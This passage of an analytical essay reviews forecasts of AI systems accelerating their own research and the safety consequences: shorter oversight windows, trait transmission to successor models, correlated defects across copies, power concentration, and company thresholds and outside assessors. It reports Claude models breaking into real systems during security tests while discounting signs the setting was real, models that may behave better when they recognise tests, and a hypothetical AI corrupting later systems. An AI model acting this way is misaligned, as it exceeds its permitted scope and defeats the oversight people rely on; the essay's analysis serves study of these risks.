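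Economy-wide productivity would probably be the last measure to change. The Canadian bank RBC would look for productivity growth above 3% a year, as happened when computers and the internet spread, before calling AI a structural break. The latest quarterly figure it cites is an annual rate of 0.8%. A single quarter is weak evidence either way, but several years above 3% would be hard to explain without AI if output also rose in the sectors that use AI most and hours worked there did not.

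## Forecasts of how fast progress would become

Economic statistics reflect the effects of AI late, and measurements inside AI companies cover only the recent past, so estimating how fast progress might become requires forecasts. Some researchers build simulations, which turn guesses about a few quantities into a range of outcomes. Others weigh the evidence as a whole and estimate a probability. A simulation's assumptions are easier to see, but most of them are also judgements.

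### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after a company has fully automated its AI research. They assume that it can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI workers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software. The simulation needs four numbers:

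| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when the number of researchers doubles, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five researchers, who expected AI progress as a whole to become 2 to 20 times as fast. For the middle value of r, Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it up and down. The largest adjustment doubles it, because better algorithms make AI more capable as well as cheaper. Without that doubling, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. The distance to the limits is the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it by comparing the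 computation needed to train such an AI with what a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, then adding guesses about how far a learning system could surpass the brain.

A computer draws one value for each input at random and calculates one possible future, then repeats this many times. For every input except the distance to the limits, equal ratios are equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Each doubling of software takes

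2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, and r falls steadily until it reaches zero at the limit. With the middle values, the first doubling takes 11 days instead of the recent three months, and the next takes about 3% less. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, r drops below 1 and progress starts to slow.

In 57% of the simulated futures, AI advances at least as much in one year as it would in three years at the recent pace, and in 18% at least as much as it would in ten. Half of recent progress came from growth in computation. The simulation holds computation fixed, so software has to advance by six years' worth at its recent pace to produce three years of overall progress.

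The feedback loop contributes little to the 57%. If software kept improving at its initial speed, a sixfold speed-up would be enough, and the initial speed-up is larger than that in 60% of the simulated futures. Feedback speeds up some futures and slows down others, and over a year the two effects roughly cancel. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Three years of progress fit into four months in 41% of the simulated futures, compared with about 21% if the initial speed never changed. The best-known result is therefore mainly a forecast of a large speed-up, and only partly a forecast of self-sustaining acceleration.

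Davidson and Houlden don't trust the exact numbers. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach. Holding the number of chips fixed probably makes the forecast too low. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe and that earlier AI has not already used up the easy improvements, which could make it too high. Another version has automation build up gradually and starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. In that version, the chance of three years' progress in one year is about the same, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%.

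### Odds for software, chips and factories

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that AI progress could keep accelerating if AI automated only one of the three ways to improve it. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

Chip production would probably be the last route to start, but it has the highest odds of r exceeding 1. Forethought puts r at around 1 for software and about 4 for chip technology, though some experts think today's chip designs are near their physical limits. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in robot design would push r above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

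The routes also reinforce one another, because their values of r add up. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would sustain acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three routes together would. The combined odds are not higher because the routes could fail for the same reason. For instance, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence did little to help research. The estimates exclude regulation and other human choices, and they are not tied to dates.

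### A model in three stages

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does attach dates. Its best-known work is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their median dates were later. The group's later model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), divides the path to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, into three stages:

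1. **Automated coding.** The model starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of programming task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. It extends the trend until AI can replace a company's entire programming staff, allowing for slower growth in chips and for AI's own contribution to research.
2. **Automated research judgement.** AI gets better at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research. This takes longer if a shortage of experimental compute limits what faster coding can achieve.
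3. **The feedback loop.** AI researchers improve the judgement of their successors. Progress accelerates if judgement improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. Otherwise it fades until the company adds chips.

The third stage is the main difference from Davidson and Houlden, who extrapolate from past efficiency gains. Modelling judgement is probably better, since faster coding helps little once experiments are the bottleneck, but there is much less data on judgement.

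Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own inputs. It gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. In his published forecast, Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips.

### How the forecast moved to 2027

The December 2025 model put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because the forecasters now assumed AI would speed up research less before then. They moved their dates earlier again over the next eleven months.

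AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements showed time horizons growing faster than they had assumed, so they shortened the doubling time they expected from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. The time horizon needed to replace a programming staff is a guess, and revising it can move the forecast as much as new data can.

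In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) switched to a measure that avoids this problem, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the gain, meaning this factor minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months and that replacing all programmers required a factor of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The resulting date, May 2028, is barely different from the earlier forecast.

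METR's assessment of Anthropic in November changed the forecast a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

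They checked the date by extending several trends:

| Method | AI replaces the best human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| All simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

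The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on recent figures from a single company. The earliest date, 2027, is also the least secure. It comes from keeping only the simulations that match the speed-up METR found, to which the model had given a very low probability. If the model was wrong about the speed-up, the few simulations that matched may be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They were right to abandon a forecast that had given the observed speed-up so little chance, but that doesn't show that 2027 is correct.

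### Forecasts from judgement

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests. The survey mainly asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters.

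The groups nearly agreed when METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Under that assumption, the experts' forecast was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Both groups expected to learn little from better results on RE-Bench, METR's test of day-long research tasks. Results on longer projects would therefore be more useful for settling this disagreement than better results on short ones.

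The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked them about events such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, because the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events. With only 18 participants, a few different answers could shift the medians, but the pilot shows that people who agree about the pace of AI research can still expect very different futures.

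Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark can see research that outsiders can't, but also works for a company whose value depends on such systems. In interviews with 25 AI researchers published in March 2026, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. Company researchers know more about the newest systems, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress, and the interviews don't show which explains the difference.

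In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, schools and government offices, and weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own models at once. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work, which fits the results of Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work.

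### Forecasts of different events

Many of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different events:

| Event | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress three times as fast over a two-year period | Before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% (METR) |
| AI able to build its own successor | By the end of 2028 | 60% (Clark) |
| AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | In 2027 | Likely (Lifland and colleagues) |
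| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Three years of AI progress in one year | After full automation | About 60% (Davidson and Houlden) |
| Software alone sustains acceleration | After full automation | About 50% (Forethought) |

For example, Clark's 60% is compatible with the experts' 20%. If AI could build its successor only in late 2028, little time would remain before 2029 for two years of progress at triple speed. Clark's forecast also doesn't cover what would happen afterwards. Combined with Forethought's 50%, it would imply only about a 30% chance that AI can build its successor by the end of 2028 and software alone then sustains acceleration. Even within a single 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

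People also disagree about METR's assessment largely because they have different events in mind. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he says "could still go either way". He thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

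Tadepalli (2026), whose model of research separates efficiency from capability, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the assessment is evidence about automating AI research, but not evidence that the resulting AI would quickly master everything else. Other fields may need data that AI companies can't collect quickly. This is a good reason to trust the 35% to 65% forecast less than the one about AI researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, doubts even the earlier milestone, putting the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had tried to slow down.

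### Early predictions and the measured speed-up

Several forecasters expected AI to speed up research later than it apparently did. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that AI companies' research would become about twice as fast around early 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic reached that level in October 2026, more than a year earlier than predicted. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of even the original AI 2027 scenario, which many readers had considered extreme.

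The same scenario greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 114 times as long as Google's. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) were 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is partly because real work is messier than the tasks METR uses. But a model that uses time horizons to predict when AI can replace researchers will give dates that are too early if it assumes AI performs as well on real tasks as on tidy ones.

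So AI may be speeding up research before it can handle long projects alone, perhaps because people divide those projects into many short tasks. But AI may not be the main cause of the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company began training them to reason at length. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models doubled similarly about a year later, perhaps because of the same one-time boost.

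This explanation conflicts with METR's view that AI causes most of the current speed-up. Future scores should help settle the question, because a one-time boost would not keep making progress faster. The 2027 forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right.

METR's assessment does not answer METR's own pilot question either, because it covers only one company and compares that company's pace with the pace of 2024 and 2025. The question requires two years of progress at three times the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

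### How independent the forecasters are

Most of the detailed forecasts come from a small group of people who use one another's work. Davidson and Houlden took one of their estimates of the initial speed-up from interviews conducted for AI 2027, and thank Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt for reviewing their paper. Forethought used Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r in its odds for software. One of the methods in the November update is a simple model by Davidson. Cotra, who calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the current acceleration compounded, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland. The AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's review of how well forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025.

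Agreement among these forecasters should count for much less than agreement among the same number of separate studies. An error in METR's assessment would also skew most of the forecasts made in November in the same direction. Still, sharing drafts catches mistakes, and the forecasters don't always agree. Davidson and the AI Futures Project, for example, disagree about how likely an explosion is.

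The superforecasters and the academics in the interviews are more independent of this group, but they gave their answers before the assessment appeared. METR could ask the same 18 people the pilot's questions again. If the superforecasters' estimates have also risen well above 8%, that would be better evidence than another forecast from the people who already expect an explosion in 2027.

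## What faster progress and copied workers mean for safety

Most of the safety problems people expect from self-improving AI could arise without an intelligence explosion. Even a speed-up that later levelled off would leave less time to test new systems and write laws about them. Flaws could pass from one AI system to its successor, or appear in every copy of a system at once. A company or government could turn a small lead into a large one and need fewer people to make use of it. AI companies have begun to watch for such a speed-up, but their measures so far do more to detect it than to slow it.

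### Less time for each step

If AI progress became five times faster, a government that takes two years to pass a law and put it into force would see ten years' worth of progress at the old pace in the meantime. The law may then regulate systems that companies stopped using long ago. Testing would have the same problem, because a company that releases a model every four months would fit 20 months of former progress into each release. Ord points out that such large jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems before much more capable ones arrive.

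Outside review is already slow compared with AI progress. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models up to 15 July. METR published its review of the part on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff. If AI advances at twice the old pace, it makes more than seven months of progress at the old rate in that time. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that once a model helps to build its successor, any oversight has to happen before the public hears of the advance.

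If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations will adopt AI slowly, there may be more time to write laws on its use, but there will be no extra time to write rules for research inside AI companies.

AI can speed up safety research too, but how much depends on how much of the work a computer can check. Suppose AI makes checkable tasks ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If 95% of the research that makes AI more capable is checkable, that research becomes 6.9 times as fast. If only 80% of safety research is checkable, it becomes 3.6 times as fast and falls behind capability research. A company could close most of this gap by hiring. With three times as many people on the 20% that a computer can't check, safety research would be 6.8 times as fast, assuming the added people are as productive as the existing ones.

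Nobody knows the real shares, but some kinds of safety work are clearly easier to check than others:

| Safety work | Can a computer check the result? |
|---|---|
| Finding security holes in a company's software | Usually, because a test can show that the hole is real |
| Finding a flaw that researchers planted in a test model | Yes, because the researchers know the answer |
| Finding a flaw that nobody planted | Only partly, because finding nothing may just mean that the search was poor |
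| Judging whether a test resembles real use | Hardly, because much of the real use has not happened yet |
| Deciding how much risk to accept | No, because people disagree about it |

In the best result so far, Claude agents did far better than two researchers at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build experiments, but they did not respond to feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

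Safety research requires that kind of judgement at least as much as other research does. If an agent misjudges an idea for making a model more efficient, the next training run will probably reveal the mistake, but a wrong conclusion that a model is safe may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. AI will therefore speed up safety research, but it will probably help least with the work that companies most need done before they let a new model build the next one.

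### Flaws that pass to successors

Developers use existing models to write training examples, grade answers and program the software that trains new models. Any of these uses can pass a flaw from the existing model to the new one. If a model gives flattering answers higher marks than they deserve, for example, its successor will learn to flatter.

Some traits can also spread through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything else, then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

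Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a more serious flaw. The first model, the teacher, had learned to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

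The effect occurs only if the teacher and student start from the same base model or nearly identical ones. When Cloud and colleagues used one company's model as the teacher and another's as the student, the trait did not pass on. The student also has to train on the numbers, since showing them in a prompt had no such effect. A mathematical result helps explain why the shared starting point matters. If two networks start with the same parameters, a small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's also tends to bring its parameters closer, whatever the output is about.

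So a successor trained from a new random starting point should not inherit traits in this hidden way, but one made by training the same base model further could. The obvious routes, such as biased grading, can pass on traits in both cases.

The experiments also cover only one handover from teacher to student. If half of a trait's strength survived each handover, about 3% would remain after five generations, compared with 77% if 95% survived each time. A trait could also grow stronger if it helped models score well in training. The effect of repeated handovers matters more with self-improvement, which would produce more generations in a given time, with fewer people examining each one.

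Ord raises the worse possibility that a single AI with its own aims deliberately corrupts all later systems. The owl experiments suggest that reading through training data would be a poor defence against this. They are not evidence that it would happen, because the teachers were not trying to pass anything on.

One reply is that this kind of inheritance already happens. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), says people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. No known disaster has followed, though people checked much more of the work than they would in a largely automated laboratory. Companies also test each new model, which gives them another chance to catch a flaw.

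How reassuring this is depends on whether the tests can fail for the same reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere without anyone noticing is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report gives four arguments for this conclusion, based on earlier models, deliberately flawed training, the actual training process and tests of the models themselves. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

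Suppose each of the four arguments has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all four are wrong is 0.16% if they fail independently, but still 20% if a single mistake would undermine them all. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This is a useful extra check, but it should not count as an independent one because Claude may share the blind spots of the models under review.

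### One defect in every copy

Human employees make different mistakes, so they catch many of each other's. If two reviewers each independently miss a tenth of all faults, one fault in a hundred gets past both. Two copies of one model may miss the same faults, in which case one in ten still gets through.

Several accidents in 2026 looked like a repeated defect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In all four, the instructions described the setting as a simulation, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake, so the models were not the only cause. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real as they pursued their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. However, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents when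 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Copies also make it easier to redirect a workforce. A manager who wants 10,000 employees to do something illegal has to persuade or deceive many of them, any of whom may refuse or tell the police. With 10,000 copies of an AI, the manager may only need to change the underlying model or an instruction the copies share. An outsider who gained control of either could do the same.

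The reply is that the similarity that makes copies dangerous also makes them easier to correct. Testing one copy gives information about all of them, and a company can replace a faulty model everywhere within hours, faster than any employer can retrain a human workforce.

This works well for common defects, but rare ones are harder to find. Suppose ten million copies each finish 100 tasks a day, a billion in total. A defect that appears once in ten million tasks then appears 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that a defect is rarer than that, a tester needs about 30 million tasks without a failure. The copies could complete these in about 45 minutes. But if a person spent one minute judging each result, checking them all would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 years of full-time work. Cheap copies therefore help with testing only if a computer can recognise a failure.

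Testing one copy covers the others only if they behave the same way when given different instructions, documents and tools. In its August report, Anthropic treats misalignment that depends on context as a separate problem. The limitations it lists include that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass all 30 million tests.

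Companies can reduce the danger of copied mistakes by giving a new model to a few users first and by using models from different families to review important work. However, gradual release delays the benefits of a better model, and the reviewing model may be less capable than the one it reviews. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting in medical, financial or military work, where one mistake repeated millions of times could do far more damage than scattered human errors.

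### Larger leads and fewer necessary people

If two companies improve at the same steady rate, the one that starts three months ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. If efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's algorithms are always about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. In the earlier example of accelerating research (λ = 0.75, β = 0.5), a three-month lead also starts as a factor of 1.4, but grows to 2.2 after two years and 4.4 after 31 months. The follower improves just as fast at each stage but reaches it three months later, and the leader's efficiency grows by a larger factor in each successive three months.

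Ord therefore expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Outsiders might not see the lead growing, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release an internal system (Model 2 in the August report) that appears more powerful than its Mythos models.

Several things make it harder for one AI company to keep pulling further ahead. Ideas spread through publications and staff who change jobs, and followers avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. A shortage of chips for experiments can also slow the leader down. But AI workers don't change employers, and a company that fears helping its competitors will publish less. Anthropic cited this fear as its reason for redacting METR's assessment.

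The second part of the argument is that copied workers would weaken a check on powerful organisations, all of which depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Employees can resign, officials can refuse an order and soldiers can decline to shoot, but someone with enough chips could replace those who refused with copies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter on the pace of AI development. Companies have reason to listen while they still need those employees, but they would have much less reason if they ran mainly on copies.

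In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust that helps to govern the company, so human staff still have some formal say. A workforce of AI copies would have none, and the staff's influence would disappear unless the law or the company's rules gave it to somebody else.

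How AI improves affects how concentrated power becomes. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, because a single developer could carry it out with a fixed stock of chips. An explosion that also depended on making more chips would spread power across many countries and industries, because it would need mines, chemicals, specialised machines, factories and electricity. Most of their owners could demand payment or refuse to supply. Building factories also takes years, which gives governments time to react.

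The slower route is not safe by itself. A few firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a government that controlled those firms could gain a great deal of power. If robots eventually did the mining and building, suppliers in other countries would also lose their influence. Still, because of the difference between the routes, research with a fixed number of chips deserves particular attention. A huge expansion of factories would show up in trade statistics, but a tenfold increase in the efficiency of a company's algorithms would not.

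### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company set itself a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that there are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which requires that:

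- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two;
- this holds both against the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and against the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help;
- automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips;
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

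Doubling the pace of progress is much more demanding than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra estimates that it may take a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. But it is less demanding than a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic may keep adding people and chips. OpenAI chose a higher bar for its most serious level of self-improvement. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, one way to reach that level is for AI to cut the time between generations of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months in a row.

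Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to test alignment more systematically and report the results to outside reviewers. In the policy, Anthropic separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

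These plans would improve the chance of noticing sabotage or a flawed model, but they would delay the next model only if someone at Anthropic decided that the findings justified it. The company has a strong reason not to delay. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company will lose to its rivals without it.

### METR's reviews and the line at two

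METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research. In May 2026, it examined a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models had a very low chance of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

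The February judgement rested mainly on that survey, which covered only 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if all 16 people in a random sample answer no to a question, as many as 17% of the whole staff could answer yes, by the usual statistical standard. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any report that the model had automated an important field of research.

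The August report took acceleration more seriously. Its public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

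In its November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, writing for herself rather than METR, thought the evidence up to October showed that Anthropic had crossed it.

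The difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing for safety and mattered only because the policy sets its threshold at two. The underlying measurements are far less precise than that. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Given this uncertainty, a company can wait until even the low end of the range is above two, or act as soon as the range includes two. By METR's October figures, Anthropic would still be waiting under the first rule and would already have acted under the second. The second rule is better for a warning that leads mainly to more monitoring, because a false alarm does little harm.

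Anthropic then changed its public position quickly, as Zinner showed by comparing three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model alone probably did not meet the threshold. That is compatible with the announcement, which concerned a trend rather than a single model.

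A threshold based on expectations gives earlier warning than one based on test scores, which describe research already done. But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a measurement. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the company redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and frequent changes make it harder to hold the company to an earlier promise. New versions of Anthropic's policy took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, and the August report describes an updated threshold for automated research. But the current wording covers the partial automation that METR said the February report had overlooked, and Anthropic publishes the changes between versions. It is safer to have someone else decide whether the company has met the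 threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's governing trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see only what a company chose to send them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked for METR on such terms. They based their review solely on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's assessment of the pace of research, published 16 days later, had much better access. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced closer arrangements, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

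| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of research pace, November | Internal data and interviews, but no trials of unreleased models | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the strongest evidence |
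| Six METR staff placed at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed area for each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison helps explain the assessors' access but overstates their power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic has invited in, can only publish its findings.

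Publication can still help a good deal. Assessors inside a company can find out about a powerful model months before its release, or learn that the company will never release it. They can compare the public and private versions of a report, as METR did with the factor of 1.97. Anthropic also expects its outside evaluators to check whether it follows its safety practices and to report incidents.

Embedded assessors are less likely to notice what nobody in the company has noticed. METR reports that both it and Anthropic's researchers are significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Embedding assessors also does not delay the company's work. If six assessors concluded that a model was too dangerous to use for research, the company could still use it.

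### Proposals to slow the loop

Some proposals go beyond monitoring. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The proposal would create the means to slow development, such as ways for countries to check each other's compliance, but would not slow it directly. These tools would take time to build and might be impossible to improvise during a rapid acceleration.

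Company leaders have moved in the same direction, though not consistently. In June, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) opposes a general pause but proposes a law for the leading companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

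A fixed wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If the wait lasts 75 days, or about two and a half months, it could lengthen successive generations as follows:

| Time to build the next model | With the wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14.5 months | 21% |
| 6 months | 8.5 months | 42% |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 83% |
| 1.5 months | 4 months | 167% |

The wait would therefore greatly slow a rapid acceleration but have little effect on development at an ordinary pace. In Ord's analysis, a singularity also requires generation time to fall towards zero, which the wait would prevent. But the delays in the table are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model would have made them 1.5 times as fast, they would lose only 25 of the 75 days.

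The wait's effect also depends on what happens during it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on their assessment at Anthropic, so 60 to 90 days is about long enough for a similar investigation if it starts at once, but far too short to pass a new law. If the wait includes no test that the model could fail, it would only postpone the same decision.

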